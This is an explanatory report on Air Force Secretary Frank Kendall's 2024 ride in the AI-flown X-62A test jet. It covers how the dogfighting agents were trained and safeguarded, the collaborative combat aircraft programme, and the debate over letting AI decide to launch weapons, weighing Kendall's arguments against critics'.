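# Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's 2024 flight in the AI-piloted X-62A

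## What was the X-62A, and why was the Air Force teaching software to fly it?

On 2 May 2024 Frank Kendall, the civilian head of the United States Air Force, rode in the front seat of the X-62A while artificial intelligence (AI) software flew it in mock combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. The X-62A was a one-off experimental F-16 kept at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Copp (2024), in *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard flew against*, reported for the Associated Press that Kendall said after landing that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons in war. Engineers and test pilots can mostly judge how well software manoeuvres a jet, but whether it should decide to fire is also a matter of law and policy. Kendall's position and the Air Force's buying plans are important context for his remark.

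### The office and its holder

The Air Force, like the Army and the Navy, has a civilian secretary. Under the U.S. Code's *Secretary of the Air Force*, the President appoints the Secretary from civilian life with the Senate's consent, and nobody may take the post within seven years of leaving active duty as a commissioned officer. The Secretary works under the Secretary of Defense and must keep the department's programmes in line with his policies and the President's. The job includes recruiting, training, supplying and equipping the Air Force, and equipping expressly includes research and development. The Secretary provides forces to the combatant commanders, the senior officers who direct combat. Kendall therefore had a great deal of say over whether the Air Force bought AI-flown jets, but very little over when their missiles would be fired.

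According to his official biography, the U.S. Air Force's *Frank Kendall*, Kendall graduated from the military academy at West Point in 1971, earned a master's degree in aerospace engineering at the California Institute of Technology a year later, and served eleven years as an active-duty Army officer. He then moved between the Pentagon and industry, including two years as head of engineering at the missile maker Raytheon. From 2012 to January 2017 he was Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. As Air Force Secretary from July 2021 to January 2025, he oversaw an annual budget of more than $173 billion and nearly 700,000 people, including the Space Force, civilians and reserves.

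Kendall also took a law degree in 2004 and worked on human rights, mostly unpaid. He chaired the board of the Tahirih Justice Center and sat on the boards of Amnesty International USA and the Center for Victims of Torture. (He also sat on the board of Leidos, a defence contractor, in the four years before he became Secretary.) None of this settles how to read his remark about weapons, but it makes it hard to believe he had never heard the objections. During the visit, he said, "At my heart, I am an aerospace engineer" (Hatch and Kozaitis, *SecAF Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards AFB*). Since leaving office he has written a book on autonomous weapons, *Lethal Autonomy*, which came out in July 2026.

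### A jet that imitates other jets

The X-62A began as an ordinary two-seat F-16D. Engineers rebuilt it with flight controls they could program to mimic the handling of other aircraft, and it first flew in that form in 1992 as VISTA, the Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. It spent most of its life as a training aircraft at the Air Force Test Pilot School. William Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said in *NF-16D VISTA becomes X-62A* (Casem, 2021) that almost a thousand students and staff had used it to practise testing simulated aircraft with dangerously poor flying qualities. In June 2021 the Air Force renamed it the X-62A, using the X designation reserved for aircraft meant for radical experiments.

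By then an upgrade was under way, and the Air Force finished it in 2022, adding three new software suites and far more computing power. The most relevant addition is the System for Autonomous Control of the Simulation, which lets outside software fly the jet. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes Que Harris, a flight-controls engineer at Lockheed Martin, calling the result a "sandbox for autonomy". The software sends commands to the jet's flight controls as if it were controlling a simulated model of the jet, so a program trained in a simulator can send the same kind of commands on its first real flight. The jet's older ability to imitate other aircraft also remained useful, because the X-62A can mimic an uncrewed aircraft such as the MQ-20 as well as an F-16.

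The software that flies the jet during an engagement is called an AI agent. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) each flew their own, and engineers could swap one for another in minutes. According to Johns Hopkins APL, none of the agents could have flown the X-62A without a connecting framework that the laboratory wrote. The laboratory also built models of weapons for the tests, in which the missiles were simulated.

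A safety pilot sat in the aircraft throughout and could disengage the agent and take the controls. Software limits, called safety trips, also guarded against collisions and manoeuvres outside the permitted range. Having a human in the cockpit let the school fly software that could not yet be certified. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a procedure for certifying machine-learning agents to run flight-critical systems, partly because nobody fully understands how such agents reach their outputs.

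### How an agent learns, and what it flew

These agents learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning, whereas older autopilots follow if-then rules that experts write by hand. As the agent fights in a simulator, a scoring rule rewards good moves and penalises bad ones, and the training program adjusts the agent to make good moves likelier. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts the number of simulated runs in the "billions". One early agent, the subject of *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), had several sets of learned behaviours, each trained for a different part of a fight, and a layer above them that chose which to use from moment to moment. After simulator training, the agent flies the real jet, engineers feed the flight data back into the simulator,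 and training resumes. In the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*, an official described updating agents on flight data and flying them again within hours. The real flights were needed because a simulator leaves things out. The early simulations, for example, had no rule against overstressing the airframe, and the team had to add one before an agent flew an actual F-16.

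Most of this work belonged to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began in 2019. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament whose winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. ACE agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests against* (2024) counts 21 test flights from then until September 2023, during which more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed. (Air & Space Forces Magazine places the 21 flights before the dogfights, so the exact total is uncertain.) In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16, the first dogfight between an AI agent and a human in real aircraft. The agent began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and finished nose to nose, with the jets coming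 within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to step in. Officials did not disclose who won. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, told Defense One and other reporters (2024) that the question missed much of what the team had been testing, since the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. That is a fair answer about a safety test, but it doesn't tell outsiders how good the agents were.

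Dogfighting, formally called within-visual-range combat, is close fighting with guns or short-range missiles. Pilots have to master its basic manoeuvres before they go on to anything more complicated. It is also dangerous, and Valpiani pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16s and F/A-18s over the past few decades. The reasoning for choosing dogfights was that if learned software could be safe in them, it could probably be safe in calmer flying. Gray made the same point to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, saying that "Dogfighting was the problem to solve" and that the lessons would carry over to any task for an autonomous system. That may be true of flying, but it is less obvious that the lessons carry over to choosing what to shoot at, which is a different kind of task.

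### The aircraft the Air Force meant to buy

The Air Force wanted AI agents for a new class of uncrewed jet, the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), not for its F-16 squadrons. CCAs would fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. Some would carry missiles for air combat, and others might jam radars, scout or strike ground targets. Kendall said ACE's successes had contributed to his decision to go ahead with the CCA programme.

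Reporters tended to describe the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program as a plan for a fleet of 1,000 or more. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kendall derived that number in March 2023 by assuming two CCAs for each of 200 new fighters and two for each of 300 F-35s, and he called it a planning assumption, not an inventory objective. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024) shows a request of $557 million for fiscal year 2025 and projected spending of $3.1 billion in 2029. In April 2024, the month before Kendall's flight, the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft. It hoped to have the first operational jets before the end of the decade.

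Cost was one motive. Kendall wanted each CCA to cost between a quarter and a third as much as an F-35, and The War Zone's *CCA Loyal Wingmen Drones To Cost Quarter To Third Of An F-35* put the lower figure at just under $20.6 million. An uncrewed aircraft needs no life support, cockpit controls or ejection seat, and leaving out that weight saves money. CCAs should also be cheaper to maintain. Pilots can practice with them in simulators, so the aircraft would fly less and wear out more slowly.

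The larger worry was China. Kendall jokingly opened a speech in September 2023 with the words "China, China, China", which his audience had come to expect. China had built up long-range missiles and air defences that threatened American bases and aircraft, and Copp reported that its air force was on course to outnumber America's. Kendall thought the United States could never afford enough crewed fighters to keep ahead in numbers. Cheap uncrewed jets might make up some of the difference, and they would also give an enemy more targets to use missiles on.

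None of that strictly requires AI. A pilot on the ground could fly a cheap jet, and Kendall himself once suggested thinking of CCAs as remotely controlled versions of the pods and weapons that hang under a fighter's wings. But an enemy can jam a radio link, and a pilot in combat has little attention to spare for steering two more aircraft. CSIS's *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* describes the intended autonomy as the ability to follow orders in combat without step-by-step instructions. Pilots would have to accept flying next to such a machine, and General Mark Kelly, who had led Air Combat Command, warned that they would resist the technology unless satisfied that it was safe and could be trusted. If a jet can keep fighting after losing its radio link, someone also has to decide beforehand what it may do with its missiles.

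### In the loop, on the loop, and autonomous

Three terms come up in arguments about that, and they concern the decision to fire rather than who is flying. An uncrewed jet could take off, manoeuvre and land with no human help and still be unable to shoot without permission.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. If a CCA's radar picks up an enemy fighter, for example, the CCA follows it and works out a shot, but holds fire until the pilot of a nearby crewed jet approves. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches this to what the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls a semi-autonomous weapon system, one that engages only targets an operator has selected. The match is a little loose, because the directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), lets the operator select a whole group at once, such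 as "a particular flight of enemy aircraft", and leave the timing of each shot to the machine. Selecting a type of aircraft, wherever it turns up, is not enough.

With a human on the loop, a person supervises and can stop the machine but need not approve each engagement. Here the CCA picks out the enemy fighter and fires by itself, while a nearby pilot watches on a display and can call off the attack. The value of this supervision depends on whether the pilot has time to notice a mistake and act on it, and in a dogfight there may be only seconds.

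An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. For example, a CCA might be sent to patrol an area beyond radio contact, with instructions to shoot down any enemy fighter it finds there. People would have chosen the area and the kind of target, but not the particular aircraft it destroyed. The Congressional Research Service calls this "human out of the loop". The directive's definition also covers a CCA whose pilot is watching and ready to override it, since that aircraft can also select a target and fire without being told.

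## What happened on the flight of 2 May 2024?

Kendall announced the flight on 9 April 2024, more than three weeks beforehand. At a hearing on the Air Force's 2025 budget, he told the defence subcommittee of the Senate Appropriations Committee that he would go up in an AI-flown F-16 that spring, with a pilot who would "just be watching". Copp (2024), in *AI-operated fighter jet will fly Air Force secretary on test run*, also quoted his hope that "neither he or I will be needed to fly the airplane". There is only one X-62A, although Copp described the jet as one of several F-16s that the Air Force had converted for drone flight. In a press release on 17 April, Kohler wrote that Kendall would fly "soon" but gave no date.

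### From the briefing room to the runway

The Air Force let the Associated Press and NBC watch on condition that they report nothing until the flight was over. The Associated Press (2024) gave operational security as the reason and called the flight secret, but Kendall had already told the Senate about it, so only the date and details can have been secret. Reporters at the base could see the jet leave and return and could question Kendall afterwards, but they could not have measured the forces on the aircraft. The figures in the Associated Press story therefore probably came from the Air Force or Kendall, though the Associated Press doesn't say so.

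Kendall spent the morning at the Test Pilot School. According to Hatch and Kozaitis, he sat through briefings and took questions from students, some of them from Australia, Canada and Switzerland. An Air Force photograph shows Colonel Valpiani, the school's commandant, giving him final instructions before the flight. Kendall then climbed into the front seat. An Associated Press photograph shows Major Ryan Forystek getting in with him, and the caption calls Forystek an X-62A pilot for the Secretary's flight. The jet has two seats, so Forystek was almost certainly the safety pilot.

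The orange and white X-62A took off around midday. Rebecca Grant, in an opinion piece for Fox News (2024), wrote that it flew to restricted military airspace east of Bakersfield and west of the Nevada border, where pilots may fly supersonic and practise dogfights. According to a photo caption in The Aviationist's *AF Secretary Kendall Flies In AI-Controlled X-62 VISTA at Edwards AFB* (2024), a two-seat F-16D chased the X-62A during the flight. It is unclear from the caption whether the F-16D was the opponent or a separate aircraft keeping watch.

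### One engagement, step by step

The Air Force has published no log of the engagements that followed, but Kendall's descriptions, press reports and what is known of the 2023 dogfights are enough to piece together a typical one. Each engagement was a test point, meaning a planned manoeuvre or fight with set starting conditions.

The two crews first flew to their starting positions. In a defensive set-up, the opponent typically begins behind the aircraft under test, which has to escape. In a nose-to-nose set-up, the jets fly towards each other and neither starts with much of an advantage. The 2023 dogfights included both, but nobody has said which the team chose for Kendall. He spoke of "10 or a dozen different situations", so the starting positions probably varied. The Associated Press described the jets as going "nearly nose to nose", so at least one fight may well have begun head-on.

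Kendall himself then handed the jet over to the agent. "I had a button on my stick where basically I initiated the automation," he told an AI conference in Washington on 8 May, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force’s Kendall* (2024). Once he pressed it, the agent flew the aircraft, and the two men on board only had to watch the instruments and the other jet.

At least once during the flight, the X-62A chased the crewed F-16 in a circle while each tried to reach a position from which it could launch a missile, according to Kendall's description in Defense One's *AI-powered F-16 impresses ride-along SECAF in dogfight*. An F-16's gun points forward, and a short-range missile has to detect its target before launch, so each side tries to point its nose at the other aircraft while staying out from in front of the other's nose. It usually does this by turning more tightly or more quickly than its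 opponent until the opponent is in front. Two F-16s perform much alike, so neither can easily out-turn the other, and a small error in speed or angle can decide the fight. Kendall described the contest as one of flying "the most optimal possible trajectory".

The Associated Press reported that the jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour and that Kendall experienced 5g, five times the normal force of gravity. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g√(n² − 1)), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and n is the load in multiples of g. At 550 miles an hour and 5g, the jet would complete a circle about a mile and a half across in a little over half a minute. The real turns will have differed, since the jet may not have reached its top speed and its heaviest load at the same moment, and the turns were not level for long.

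Both aircraft lost height in the turns because hard turning creates a lot of drag. When the engine cannot make up for the drag, an aircraft has to slow down or descend. Descending lets a pilot trade height for speed, so a turning fight tends to become a downward spiral. In training, pilots stop the spiral at an agreed minimum altitude, or floor, well above the ground, so that they have room to recover from a mistake. Kendall said at a Mitchell Institute roundtable in July 2026 that the floor for this flight was 10,000 feet. When the aircraft reached it, "the AI would pop the airplane back up and go back into the maneuver," Military Times quoted him as saying.

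Kendall was recalling this more than two years later, and his account doesn't settle what pulled the jet up. He credited the AI, and he may well have been right. According to The Aviationist, as early as December 2022 agents in the X-62A could manoeuvre against a simulated opponent while staying within the limits of real airspace. But the jet's safety trips might have pulled it up instead. Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, quotes Valpiani as saying that the X-62A could test immature software that "may perform poorly" without ever really putting the aircraft or its crew at risk. It might have been hard to tell from the front seat whether the agent had pulled up because it had learned to stay above the floor or a safety system had intervened. The agent went straight back into the fight, which suggests that it pulled the jet up itself, since a safety system would probably have ended the test point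 or handed the jet to the safety pilot.

The test point ended when someone switched the agent off. According to Grant, Kendall said they left the automation on for "a minute or two" at a time and then turned it off. She doesn't say where he said this or who turned it off. A human pilot presumably then flew the X-62A to the next starting position, and Kendall pressed his button again.

### The figures, and where they come from

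Nobody fired a live weapon; the agents were manoeuvring for a short-range missile or gun shot, which would have been simulated. The flight lasted about an hour. Kendall recalled ten or a dozen engagements of a minute or two each, which comes to between 10 and 24 minutes. If his recollection is about right, the agents flew for less than half of the hour, and the rest went on getting to the range, setting up each fight and going home. Several reports made it sound as if the fighting had lasted the full hour. FLYING (2024) wrote of an "hourlong simulated battle", and Grant of "an hour of aerial engagements and dogfights".

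During the flight, Kendall saw three versions of the agent. If the team divided the engagements evenly, each version flew about four of them. The opponent was a human pilot whom Kendall called "very good", with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of flying. DefenseScoop and Defense One both give that figure, but they were reporting the same talk, so Kendall is the only source for it. He didn't name the pilot, and neither article gives the pilot's hours in F-16s.

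The figures for speed, load and distance likewise come from very few sources. The Los Angeles Times' *An AI-powered fighter jet took the Air Force’s leader* gives all three, but it is the Associated Press story under another headline. FLYING also took its speed and distance from the Associated Press. Task & Purpose's *An AI-piloted F-16 flew the Air Force’s top leader in a dogfight* also reports that the manoeuvres reached 5g, but gives no source. The figures are ordinary for an F-16, and the limited sourcing does not make them doubtful, but their repetition in half a dozen places does not independently confirm them.

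The Associated Press says that the two aircraft raced within 1,000 feet of each other, half the 2,000 feet that the Air Force reported for the closest of the 2023 dogfights. The AP doesn't say whether they were flying toward each other at that distance, which affects how much time there was to react. Two jets flying straight at each other, each at 550 miles an hour, would cover 1,000 feet in about six-tenths of a second, while jets turning the same way could have far more time.

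A load of 5g is uncomfortable, making a 180-pound man feel as though he weighed 900 pounds, but it is well within the aircraft's limits. Grant noted that F-16 test pilots routinely pull up to 9g. Kendall was 75, according to Task & Purpose, and it is unknown whether the team held the agents back for his sake.

The Associated Press counted about two dozen similar flights since the first dogfight in September 2023, so the test team had a good deal of practice at running such engagements by May 2024.

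After the jet landed, Kendall climbed out grinning. He told the Associated Press that he would trust such software to decide whether to launch weapons. He also took questions from the base's test staff.

### Who was flying, and when

The two versions of the Air Force's press release, both by Hatch and Kozaitis, differ on how long Kendall and the safety pilot left the controls alone. DVIDS, the military's media service, posted the first, *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (2024), at 12:15 on 3 May, the day after the flight. According to that version, neither of them touched the controls "throughout the entire test flight". According to the version now on the Air Force's website, they left the controls alone "throughout several test runs against an adversary aircraft".

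The change came quickly. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* (2024), a listing dated 6 May, already has the opening sentence of the revised release, and FLYING wrote of "a series of test runs" in the week after the flight. The new version has no note explaining the change. It may have been a correction, but it may also have been a by-product of a general rewrite, because the new version adds the morning with the students and a quotation in which Kendall says he felt "no apprehension".

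By then the first wording had spread. Task & Purpose wrote that an "AI-powered brain" had done all the flying. It added that, according to the Air Force, nobody on board touched the controls during the hour-long flight. The Aviationist repeated the claim about the "entire test flight". A reader of either article would naturally conclude that the software had taken off and landed.

Taken literally, the first release's wording can't be right, since Kendall had to press a button on his control stick to start the agent. Pressing a start button isn't flying, but he had to press it ten or a dozen times, and he wouldn't have needed to restart the agent if it had flown from take-off to landing. Both releases and Kendall's account fit a reading in which the agent flew each engagement from the press of the button until someone switched it off, nobody moved the controls in the meantime, and a human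 flew the rest. This only requires reading "entire test flight" in the first release a little loosely, to mean the parts of the flight that were the test.

Grant says the take-off and landing were "hand-flown". She gives no source for this either, but it fits the other accounts. The agents that Kendall described had learned to dogfight, and nothing in the accounts suggests that they could also land. Forystek was probably the pilot for both the take-off and the landing. Kendall had spent his military career in the Army, and a test team would have had no reason to let its passenger land the only X-62A in existence.

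### What the Air Force has not disclosed

Kendall called the contest "roughly an even fight", but neither he nor the Air Force has given the result of any single engagement. An even fight could mean that the agents won half the engagements and lost half, or that most ended with both jets still circling and neither in a position to shoot, as fights between similar aircraft often do. They have not broken down the results by version either, so one of the three agents may have done much better than the others. Kendall said only that all three performed in a way suggesting the Air Force was "on the right path".

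It is also unclear whether the safety pilot ever had to step in. The Air Force said explicitly that no safety pilot did so in the 2023 dogfights, but it made no equally explicit statement about Kendall's flight. In its first release, it said that nobody touched the controls, but the revised wording covers only "several" test runs, which may not mean all ten or twelve. This is weak evidence of an intervention, since "several" may just be loose writing.

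It is unclear who built the agents. Kohler's release of 17 April lists the programme's partners but doesn't identify whose software would fly with Kendall. Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Air Force Secretary Kendall Flies in AI-piloted X-62A VISTA* (2024) credits the company with helping to host the flight and with some of the jet's control software, but not with the agents. The three versions Kendall saw could have come from three rival developers or been successive drafts of one developer's program.

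The accounts are just as vague about the simulated weapons. Kendall said the agents manoeuvred the jet into a position "to automate the engagement that might occur" with a missile or the gun. He didn't say whether an agent ever decided to take a simulated shot or only flew the jet to where a shot would have been possible.

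## What did Kendall say about letting AI launch weapons, and what did he mean?

Kendall's best-known remark about the flight is a paraphrase by Copp, who wrote that he had seen enough in the air to trust the AI, though it was still learning, with "the ability to decide whether or not to launch weapons in war". Copp quotes Kendall directly elsewhere in the story, on why the Air Force needs the technology ("It's a security risk not to have it") and on competition ("We have to keep running"). The most important word in the paraphrase, "decide", may be Kendall's or Copp's.

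### How the wording varies

The Associated Press story appeared in more than one version. The copy in the Los Angeles Times includes "in war", but some newspapers printed a shorter text that ends the sentence at "launch weapons". Few readers would have understood the two differently. More seriously, the shorter text also omits Kendall's statement that there would always be human oversight in the system when weapons are used. Its readers learned that he would trust AI to launch weapons and that arms-control experts opposed the idea, but saw no reply from him.

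The agency also filmed the day. Kurator's *New AI-powered fighter jet took Air Force chief for an historic ride*, a listing on a site that licenses news footage, says Kendall trusts AI "to fire weapons" but doesn't mention letting it decide whether to fire. Letting software fire a missile on a person's order is much less controversial than letting it make that decision. The listing quotes Kendall twice, and neither quotation is about firing. He describes AI as software that does complicated tasks, and explains that commanders might deliberately sacrifice some uncrewed aircraft to draw fire or to find the enemy.

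No direct quotation of the remark has surfaced. Neither the published story nor the description of the footage includes one, and there seems to be no public transcript of what Kendall told NBC, the other news organisation at the base. Hatch and Kozaitis left the remark out of both the Air Force's first press release and the rewritten one. The closest statement in the first release is Kendall's description of AI as taking over problems that people used to solve by making decisions: "It's automation of those decisions and it's very specific". He may have had shooting in mind, but he doesn't mention it. The remark's absence from the releases is poor evidence that he never made it, because a press office has obvious reasons to leave out a line about AI launching weapons.

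Copp's two paraphrases from Edwards are probably close to what Kendall said, and they seem to fairly summarize what he already thought. He had made both points five months earlier, at the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* quotes him as saying, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Defense Daily's *Automation Critical In Managing Future Fight, Kendall Says* quotes him at the same forum describing AI as "automation basically, still with human oversight".

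It is less clear whether he meant the software as it was on the day he flew with it. On 8 May, six days after the flight, he told the AI conference in Washington that the technology was "not quite ready yet", according to DefenseScoop. That is hard to reconcile with letting it fire real missiles. He more likely meant that he had seen enough to believe such software could be trusted with the decision to launch weapons after more work.

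### What the AI would be deciding

Suppose a pilot in a crewed fighter is leading two CCAs, and their radars detect four approaching aircraft. "Deciding whether to launch" could describe quite different jobs for the software.

In the most modest version, the pilot identifies the four aircraft as hostile and orders the CCAs to attack. The AI decides only how to manoeuvre and whether to fire at a given moment, based on whether a missile is likely to hit. This is closest to what Kendall saw at Edwards, where the only opponent was another F-16, known in advance, so the AI did not have to work out whether it was an enemy. This version also fits the promise of human oversight and what Kendall said as he was leaving office. DefenseScoop's *SECAF Kendall, looking out to 2050, predicts war winners will be combatants* (2025) quotes him as expecting crewed fighters to manage formations of CCAs "for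 the foreseeable future".

The AI might instead choose its own targets within an area. The pilot would mark off a block of sky and authorise the CCAs to shoot down any enemy aircraft inside it, and the software would identify the enemy aircraft. Kendall had been thinking about a similar case since at least 2016, when he was the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer. Breaking Defense's *Should US Unleash War Robots?* (2016) reports his example of a missile that searches a few hundred square metres of ground, picks out an armoured vehicle and attacks it. He asked whether that counted as meaningful human control but didn't answer.

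Kendall returned to the problem two months after the flight. In Breaking Defense's *When AI makes a fatal mistake, who’s to blame?* (2024), he said that American policy was to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, and "we're gonna keep that". But he thought the policy left "a lot of gray space" about how certain one has to be that something is a threat before committing a weapon to it. Human pilots face that question too, but it also applies to AI once software helps identify threats. His raising it suggests that he was already thinking beyond machines that only decide when to fire.

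The most extreme case is a CCA patrolling beyond radio contact and shooting down whatever it classifies as hostile, with nobody watching. Kendall's promise rules this out if oversight means that someone is supervising at the time. He has also spoken against something similar. In March 2026, ChinaTalk's *Iran and the DIB with SecAF Frank Kendall* asked him about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that wanted its contract to bar certain uses of its models, including what Kendall called "completely autonomous lethality with no human in the loop". He said that preventing this was good, but that existing laws and policies already prohibited it, and that such limits should come from government regulation rather than contracts with individual firms.

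His claim about existing policy is doubtful. Breaking Defense had pointed out in 2024 that the Pentagon has never required a human in the loop for lethal force. Kendall may have been using the phrase loosely, to mean no human involvement at all.

How much his promise rules out depends on what counts as oversight. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on lethal autonomous weapons, argues that people are always in control of such weapons because they design them, give them their missions and decide when and where to use them. By that standard, even the CCA out of radio contact is under human control, and a promise of oversight rules out almost nothing. Kendall seems to mean something narrower, since he talks of people watching. But in December 2023 he said that a person could "watch over what the AI is doing" and would lose by trying to intervene. A supervisor who believes that has a strong reason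 to let every shot go ahead, so a human could be on the loop throughout a fight without affecting any launch.

Kendall most likely meant that he would let the AI make the final decision to fire, within limits that people had set beforehand and with someone watching. He didn't say whether those limits would name particular aircraft or only an area and a type of target. What he saw on the flight is relevant only to the first kind of limit, but his other statements suggest that he would accept the second if the software were good enough.

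### The argument from speed

Kendall's case for letting AI decide starts with time, which he calls the critical parameter on the battlefield. At the December 2023 forum he described a DARPA briefing on simulated fights between human pilots and AI. The AI won routinely, he said, because the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to do what the AI does in a microsecond. Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023) gives the remark in full. Tenths of a second matter because two jets approaching each other at 1,200 miles an hour, as in the 2023 dogfights, close more than 500 feet in three-tenths of a second.

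He also thinks people have limited attention. In CSIS's *A Conversation with Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall* (2025), he recalled General Brown telling him that even the best pilots, when overloaded, focus on a few basic things they know they must do. Software doesn't have to simplify that way, or at least not as soon. Kendall expected that decisions in future wars would be made at machine speed and that "humans will have to oversee".

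Most of this argument is about flying, though. A pilot who reacts late in a turn loses position and may be shot down, but somebody can often decide before the turning starts whether the other aircraft is a legitimate target. Kendall told the conference on 8 May that CCAs were meant more for long-range attacks than for dogfights. Two aircraft 50 miles apart and closing at 1,200 miles an hour take two and a half minutes to meet. A missile would have to launch before then, but a pilot would usually still have time to approve or refuse the launch.

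There are two good replies. First, an enemy may jam the radio and stop the pilot's answer from arriving, which is probably a better argument for autonomy than reaction time. Second, one person may have too many shots to approve. According to Defense Daily, Kendall was talking about managing hundreds of aircraft and their weapons against as many targets. If one person had to approve a hundred shots in two and a half minutes, they would have a second and a half for each.

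The strongest objection to the speed argument is that a fast system also makes mistakes fast. Patriot air-defence batteries have had a fully automatic mode for decades, and Breaking Defense reports that in 2003, batteries mistakenly switched to that mode killed friendly aircrew. A person who takes a few seconds to approve a shot may notice in that time that something is wrong. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst interviewed in Army AL&T's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, listed two practical problems, among others, with weapons that do their own targeting: they risk friendly fire, and they could make a crisis less stable.

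Kendall likes to answer worries about automatic weapons with a story from his service. As a young officer in Europe in the 1970s, he ran a battery of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, and his console had a switch marked "automatic". On that setting, the system would have shot down aircraft by itself, based only on their direction, speed and height, and whether they were sending a signal identifying them as friendly. "We are infinitely better than that now," he said in 2023. When he told the story again in January 2025, he added that his unit "never, ever" used the automatic setting.

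With that addition, the story shows that the capability is old, but also that soldiers who had it, and who were facing the Soviet air force, preferred to have a person fire the missiles. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) gives another reason not to rely on such precedents. Earlier autonomous weapons worked in fairly bounded settings, and militaries are now putting modern AI into many more settings. Four facts about an aircraft may be enough to judge an incoming bomber, but they don't help distinguish a combatant from a farmer on a village road.

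### Software that doesn't get tired or scared

On 8 May Kendall said of AI pilots, "They don't get tired, they don't get scared, they're relentless". Soldiers do shoot the wrong people out of fear or exhaustion. In the same talk, Defense One reported, he said that American forces had made "some serious mistakes" in counterterrorism campaigns, attacking targets they should not have attacked even though they were trying hard to follow the rules. An AI has to be compared with those people, not with a pilot who never errs.

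But software can make mistakes even when nothing has malfunctioned. Kendall used to illustrate this with a leading image-recognition program, which he said in 2016 had described a baby holding a toothbrush as a young boy with a baseball bat. Even a tired or frightened person would not make that mistake. In war, a similar error might be mistaking a child with a stick for a gunman. Such errors are also harder to anticipate than human ones, because people understand what makes other people misjudge things much better than they understand what makes a neural network do so.

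Colonel Valpiani, whose school ran Kendall's flight, had a related worry about learned software. "We can ask it to do the same thing twice," he told Prince, and perhaps get completely different outcomes. A commander who knows that a pilot has been awake for 20 hours can send someone else, but has no such warning that an AI is about to misjudge a target. A fault in the trained model is also present in every aircraft running it, whereas one pilot's exhaustion affects only that pilot.

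People who had to use AI in operations were wary for similar reasons. Defense One's *Humans must be accountable for AI in war, Air Force secretary says* (2023) quotes Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, on the technology's uneven performance. She said that in a conflict, officials would more often than not put it aside, or use it only where they felt very certain of the risks.

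Kendall's favourite recent example doesn't resolve the difficulty. At the July 2026 roundtable he described a rifleman on an Army range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, and according to Military Times he found it easy to imagine that an AI would be perfect at this. It might well be, but the people who built the range have already decided which targets count as enemies and made them all visible. He also suggested that many Americans would rather have a robot than a police officer stop them in traffic, since a programmer can tell the robot not to shoot at all. That is a good argument for machines that never shoot, but a much weaker one for machines that decide when to shoot.

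### The argument from rivalry

Kendall's third argument is that other countries will let AI launch weapons anyway. In 2016 he described an Israeli experiment in which a tank detected incoming fire, turned its turret, aimed its gun at the source, and then waited for a person to pull the trigger. "It would take nothing to automate firing back, nothing," he said. He said others would take that step and wouldn't be as constrained as the United States. In July 2024 he added that adversaries would be more inclined to relax whatever limits they had as the fighting got harder.

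Kendall explained the technical side of this in a book excerpt published in June, *Frank Kendall on the trouble with banning autonomous weapons* (Kendall, 2026). He describes a modern trigger as a switch, probably a digital one, that a human decision closes over a data link. He thinks everybody accepts automating everything up to that point. To cheat on a ban, he argues, a country would only have to let the software close the switch too, and nobody could detect this without seeing detailed designs and carrying out very intrusive inspections. Whether this makes a treaty hopeless is disputed, and arms-control advocates have answers to it. Kendall adds that most of the underlying technology will advance for reasons unrelated to weapons.

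Scharre objects that fear of an arms race can create one. The Arms Control Association's review of his book *Army of None* reports his view that the main argument for building fully autonomous weapons is "the assumption that others might do so", which risks becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Kendall gives an example of this fear in his own book, where he says he has heard representatives of several liberal democracies say publicly that they will pursue the technology because they fear less principled countries will. Chinese planners can reason the same way about the United States.

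There was also little sign in May 2024 that the United States was behind. Copp reported no indication that China had found a way to test such software outside a simulator. By March 2026 Kendall thought the two countries were close, and said he couldn't claim that America was winning. That is a reason to develop AI pilots quickly, but a weaker reason to let them decide to fire, and his point about the switch weakens it further. If automating the last step takes almost no work, the United States doesn't need to do it first. It can build the aircraft, require a person's approval to fire, and remove that requirement later if an opponent leaves it no choice.

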